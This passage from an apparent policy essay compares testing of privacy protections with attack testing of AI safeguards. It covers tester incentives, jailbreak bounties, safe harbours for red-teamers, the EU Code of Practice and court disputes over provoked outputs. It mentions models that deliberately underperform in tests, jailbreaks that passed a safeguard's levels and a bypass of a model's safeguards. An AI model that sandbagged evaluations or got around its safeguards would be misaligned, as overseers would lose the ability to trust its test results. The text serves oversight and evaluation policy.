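However, a hospital cannot count on this. One researcher constructed an artificial training task in which the final model alone leaks as much as all the training steps together, so nobody can prove a tighter limit that holds for every model. The hospital could choose a smaller ε, but the extra noise would make the model less accurate. Domingo-Ferrer and others warn that acceptable accuracy usually requires an ε too large for the guarantee to mean much. NIST encourages organisations to evaluate the risk of the finished release as well, particularly when ε is above 1.

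An audit that finds nothing does not prove that the software is correct. As a positive control, the auditor could run the same attack on a version of the software with the noise switched off.

### No equivalent for AI safeguards

Differential privacy limits a precisely defined quantity, the difference one person's data makes to the result. Nobody has a comparable definition of dangerous help from an AI model. Graders disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and how much the answer helps depends on what the user already knows. Faster proof search would not solve this problem, because someone must first write down the statement to be proved.

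For AI safeguards, the nearest equivalent to differential privacy is certified robustness, the kind of guarantee that Cheng and colleagues sought for a model's decision to refuse. It covers every input within a defined distance of a given one. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a certificate covering any change to two tokens of a 20-token prompt would cover about 1.9 trillion prompts, far more than anyone could test, but not the same request translated into Swahili. Small changes to a prompt are only one of many ways to attack a safeguard, whereas the small change in the definition of differential privacy, adding or removing one person, is exactly what matters in law.

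Training a model with differential privacy would not guarantee that it lacks dangerous knowledge. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each document limits what the model can learn from one virology paper. But if 100 papers describe the same method, the limit for all of them together is ε = 100, which is no protection. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common, including dangerous knowledge.

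Developers may be able to prove narrower claims, for example that their software never shows an answer before a filter has checked it. Such a proof could support one step of a safety case, but developers would still need attack tests to check whether the filter recognises dangerous answers.

Safety claims about AI safeguards depend more on attack tests than privacy claims about a differentially private table do, because the developer has no proven limit on what a stronger attack than the one tested could achieve.

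A developer can limit what attackers can do, for example by allowing each account 100 requests a day, but this limit needs testing too. Brännvall and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that campaigns to copy its models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. A test that assumed one account per attacker would have missed nearly all of that activity.

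## Whose attacks count

Suppose a hospital's statistician, a hired security firm and a local journalist all try to re-identify patients in the same file. The statistician knows how the hospital made the file, the firm wants to be hired again, and the journalist wants a story. They may reach different results, and nobody is obliged to act on most of those results.

### Seven kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Incentive to report a successful attack |
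|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or data holder | Full | Often high at AI companies, low at hospitals | None | Weak, since a success delays the release |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the client grants | Usually high | Limited if the client chooses and pays | Mixed, since the client may go elsewhere |
| Regulator | Can demand it by law | Limited by staff numbers | High | Fairly strong |
| Academic | Usually public access only | High in a narrow field | High, unless the company funds the work | Strong |
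| Journalist | Public access only | Low in computing, high in finding people | High | Strong if the story is striking |
| Bounty hunter | Whatever the company offers | Very uneven | Works under the company's rules | Strong, since only successes earn money |
| Litigant | Public access, then whatever a court orders | Hires experts | None, but on the opposite side | Strong for successes, weak for failures |

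Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* that a company that helps choose its own tests can look good by leaving some out. For example, a developer that runs eight jailbreak tests in English and none in Swahili can get a favourable result while reporting all eight honestly.

Outsiders also report selectively. An academic who fails to re-identify anyone has little to publish, and a journalist has no story, so attacks succeed less often than published results suggest. This is less of a problem for a single finding, because others can usually check whether a named patient is in the file.

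Bounties attract many attackers, but the company sets the terms. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made a prototype safeguard answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public, and within about a week four of 339 participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the prototype also refused many harmless questions and the later version refused far fewer. But anyone who had taken the first result as evidence that the later version would withstand attack would have been wrong.

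Outsiders' main weakness is limited access. The only evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming in a test may be in its written reasoning, which companies often hide from users. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that several outside organisations received direct access to this reasoning. In other cases, outsiders review a method instead of running the test. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them itself to estimate the worst an attacker could do, and outside experts reviewed its approach. Such reviewers can spot a badly designed test, but they have to trust the company's account of how it was run and what it found.

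The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) finds that few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in keeping the list of acceptable testers short, but the claim is plausible because the work requires rare expertise and precautions similar to security clearance.

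### Who can turn a finding into a decision

Only an authority or a court can decide that a compliance claim is legally false, so everyone else has to persuade one of them. Under the GDPR, a hospital patient can complain to a supervisory authority, which can demand the data and the hospital's records. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. An academic who finds a new jailbreak has no such formal channel, but can publish it or take it to the panel.

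Government institutes have more access than academics but often no more legal power. The UK's AISI and its US counterpart test unreleased models by agreement with developers. The chairs who drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter note, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that AISI has no regulation to enforce. It can tell a developer that its safeguards failed but cannot block the release. The chairs wanted the AI Office, which can restrict a model, to have 100 staff in its safety unit. In July 2026 the Office's evaluation unit had 36.

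A finding can still have drastic effects without a formal route, as when the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to US export controls. These are a poor tool for weighing such evidence because they restrict who may receive a technology without setting a standard for how well its safeguards must work.

### Footnote 36

The EDPB draft on anonymisation includes a simplified approach that ignores differences between possible attackers. Under footnote 36, data holders can use this approach to prove that data is anonymous, but third parties cannot use it to "definitively prove" that data is personal and that the holder is breaking the law.

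The logic is sound, because data that fails this stricter test may still be legally anonymous. If a researcher shows that someone who knew every patient's admission date could identify all the patients, that does not show that anyone relevant knows those dates.

In the draft's Example 9, a company finds that its data would be identifiable if someone combined it with certain medical information. The company can then switch to the contextual approach and investigate whether any recipient could get that information. In practice, an outsider who makes the same discovery usually cannot investigate this, because the answer depends on contracts, security and the list of recipients, which only the company knows. The draft tells holders to document their tests and keep the records, but the paragraph on documentation does not ask them to publish anything.

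The asymmetry matters least for data on a public website, because everyone has access to it. An outsider who identifies people in that data with public records and ordinary software has shown that the attack is practical as well as possible in theory. The asymmetry matters most for data shared privately, where an outsider may know only the column headings.

The word "definitively" allows a sensible compromise, in which an outsider's result under the simplified approach could justify an authority in demanding the holder's contextual assessment, but not in imposing a fine. If the holder has no such assessment, that is itself a failing, as in the Doctissimo case. Without such a rule, a holder could dismiss every outside attack as unrealistic and never explain why.

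### When re-identification is a crime

In August 2016 Australia's health department published billing records covering about 2.9 million people, with encrypted identity numbers. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, worked out how to decrypt the doctors' numbers and told the department, which took the data offline. Within weeks the government introduced a bill to criminalise re-identifying data published by government agencies. The maximum penalty would have been two years in prison, and the offence would have applied retrospectively from late September.

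In December 2017 the same researchers reported that patients could be identified too. Using public facts such as dates of childbirth and surgery, they found unique records that matched seven prominent people, including members of parliament. Australia's privacy commissioner concluded in 2018 that the department had breached privacy law. The bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved in 2019.

The department's own checks had missed a weakness that three outsiders found in about a month. The bill exempted some researchers and allowed a minister to exempt others, but those who needed a minister's exemption would not be very independent, because they would have to ask the government for permission to expose its mistakes.

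In the UK, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Section 172 provides a defence for people who test how well the de-identification works. The tester must not intend to cause damage or distress, must reasonably believe that the work is in the public interest, and must notify the regulator or the organisation without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible. Journalists and academics who plan to publish have a separate defence.

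This design is much better than the Australian bill's, because testers do not need permission in advance and the duty to notify means that someone who can fix the problem learns about it. But the accused has to prove the defence, a risk that a university with lawyers can accept more easily than a student working alone.

A ban on re-identification can also make a dataset look safer without any change to the data, because prohibited methods generally do not count under *Breyer* when deciding whether data is anonymous. The same ban discourages the people most likely to discover that criminals could ignore it. The EDPB's draft accepts evidence that a prohibition does not work in practice, but someone has to be free to collect that evidence.

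There is no EU-wide offence, but an attack test on personal data still needs a legal basis because, as Brännvall and colleagues note, the test is itself processing of personal data. They read the EDPB draft as treating a holder's own tests before release as part of anonymisation, with the same legal basis as the earlier processing. An outside researcher cannot rely on that basis. If the attack succeeds, the researcher has to comply with the GDPR for data that the holder has been treating as exempt from it.

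### The position of AI researchers

People who attack AI models are more likely to lose their accounts than to face prosecution. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited most research into sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Midjourney suspended a co-author of the paper, the film artist Reid Southen, after he showed that its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

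Longpre and colleagues argue that this distorts which flaws become known. Researchers choose harmless demonstrations over dangerous ones, share findings only with friends, or publish late. Companies' access programmes do not solve the problem, because researchers with contacts inside a company seem to get in more easily. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who want more access, so it shows that the problems exist but not how common they are.

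They proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by giving those who are suspended a transparent appeal. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does little for someone whose account has been suspended. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, added proposals for standard flaw reports and a way to send each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw.

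US copyright law forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, with exemptions that the government reviews every three years. In October 2024 the government renewed an exemption for security research on software but rejected one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office reasoned that the main obstacles to this research were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption could not remove. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

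Companies have adopted parts of the proposals. Many promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws, but jailbreaks often fall outside these policies. Google's bug bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, but chose who could take part and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

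A confidential bounty can improve a safeguard, since the developer learns how it broke. It is weaker evidence for a regulator or the public, who may hear only that the developer ran a bounty and fixed the flaws that turned up.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the strongest protection for outside AI testers. Developers who sign the code must have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own staff. An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would have difficulty meeting this definition.

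Under the Code, evaluators also receive, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should have enough time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without their permission, which stops it from quietly training the model to pass the test.

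Once a model is on the market, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for continued testing. Developers may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not endangering public safety. A developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless, for example, disclosure would materially increase the risk.

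This comes close to the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers a smaller group. Developers set the criteria for admission, though they have to publish them. There is no clear protection for a student who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary account, or for anyone testing a model from a developer that has not signed, such as Meta.

Developers can skip the external evaluation before release in two cases, the first of which is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore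 skip external evaluation because the new model is similar to one that no outsider tested.

The second exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the Frontier Model Forum is right about the shortage of testers, developers could use this exception often. The uncertainty is also hard to estimate, and the estimate is left to the developer that failed to find an evaluator.

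Developers have to send the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators and justify their choice of evaluator, or show that an exception applied. The Office could use these justifications to check whether developers are really searching for attacks.

### Provoked outputs in court

A litigant may attack a model to collect evidence, and the developer may object that the attack proves nothing about normal use. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. It submitted 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, continued it almost word for word. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had broken the terms of use. The newspaper's lawyer answered that the *Times* had simply used the product to look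 for evidence of copying.

Both sides had a point, because the examples are relevant to two different claims. A long word-for-word match shows that the model retained the text, however many attempts it took. The number of attempts matters when estimating how often readers get free articles from ChatGPT. If 100 examples took 20,000 attempts by someone trying hard, the success rate was 0.5%, and the rate for ordinary users was probably far lower.

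The court has since turned to evidence about ordinary users. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 the district judge upheld the order over OpenAI's objection that it would harm users' privacy. If the conversations were a random sample and none contained text from the *Times*, the rule of three would put the rate of conversations containing *Times* text below about one in seven million. The ChatGPT logs resemble the search queries that AOL published, but a court order restricts who can see the ChatGPT logs.

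Litigants do not have to disclose all their failed attempts. In August 2024, a judge in California ruled that several authors suing OpenAI had to disclose the prompts behind the examples in their complaint, but could keep their other prompts and results confidential as part of their lawyers' preparation. This protects legal strategy, but readers cannot calculate a success rate from a complaint.

The prompts in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case before the Munich Regional Court, were less elaborate. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when simply asked for them. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for the outputs they request. In November 2025 the court ruled largely for GEMA. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, that the models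 therefore contained them, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs because simple prompts had been enough. The judgment was not final when issued.

The ruling is weaker authority for cases involving elaborate attacks. Ordinary users ask for song lyrics, so the court did not have to decide who is responsible when a tester spends days getting around a safeguard. But the court's reasoning about what a model contains does not depend on the prompt being simple.

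How much a provoked output counts as evidence for a regulator likewise depends on whether the developer claimed that such outputs "never" or "rarely" occur. Anyone who submits one should therefore state the prompts, the settings and the number of failures.

### Making tests harder to bias

One remedy is for the developer and the authority to agree on the test before anyone runs it. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. A sandbox project follows an agreed plan, but *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) finds that the Act gives little detail on testing methods. Brännvall and colleagues suggest that the plan could include a test protocol specifying the attacks, measurements and thresholds. The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes in November 2026.

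An agreed protocol prevents a company from choosing the most flattering measurement afterwards. But the company may prepare only for the attacks it knows, as with CNIL's shared library of attacks. The protocol should therefore fix the attackers' budget, their access and what counts as success, but let the testers choose some of the attacks. For example, it might give ten experts 200 hours and count as a success any answer that two biologists independently judge to be serious help.

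An authority can also set a minimum list of tests. Buscemi and colleagues describe this arrangement for sandboxes, where a technical tester chooses tests in consultation with the company and the authority can require some of them. Their software records the chosen tests in the report, so the authority can see what was not tested. They acknowledge that this reveals the conflict of interest but does not resolve it.

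In a pilot with an Italian start-up, an outside institute ran an existing jailbreak test on an assistant that helps companies write data protection assessments, and found the assistant vulnerable. This suggests that even a short, standard test can catch problems a small company has missed. Such a test would help a leading AI company less, because it will have run the standard tests already. The pilot did not try out the full tamper-proof record of the tests, so it provides no evidence that the record would stop a company from hiding a bad result.

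The third remedy is to separate the testers from the people who want to release the product. Brännvall and colleagues recommend this, following banking practice. Most AI companies have committed to little of this kind in writing. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies 0% for the role of internal audit in their safety frameworks, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%.

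Separation inside a company does not settle who pays outside testers. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

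The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them mattered most. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because a second team may fail to repeat a jailbreak even if the first team reported it honestly. But random assignment and central payment need no new science. The AI Office could collect a fee from each developer and randomly assign an evaluator from an approved pool, as long as the pool was large enough for random assignment to make a difference.

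A hospital with one dataset to release cannot support a market of testers. A shared national team could test files for many hospitals, working inside each hospital's systems, and report its results to both the hospital and the supervisory authority. The team would have the access that journalists and academics lack, and its pay would not depend on whether the hospital liked the results.
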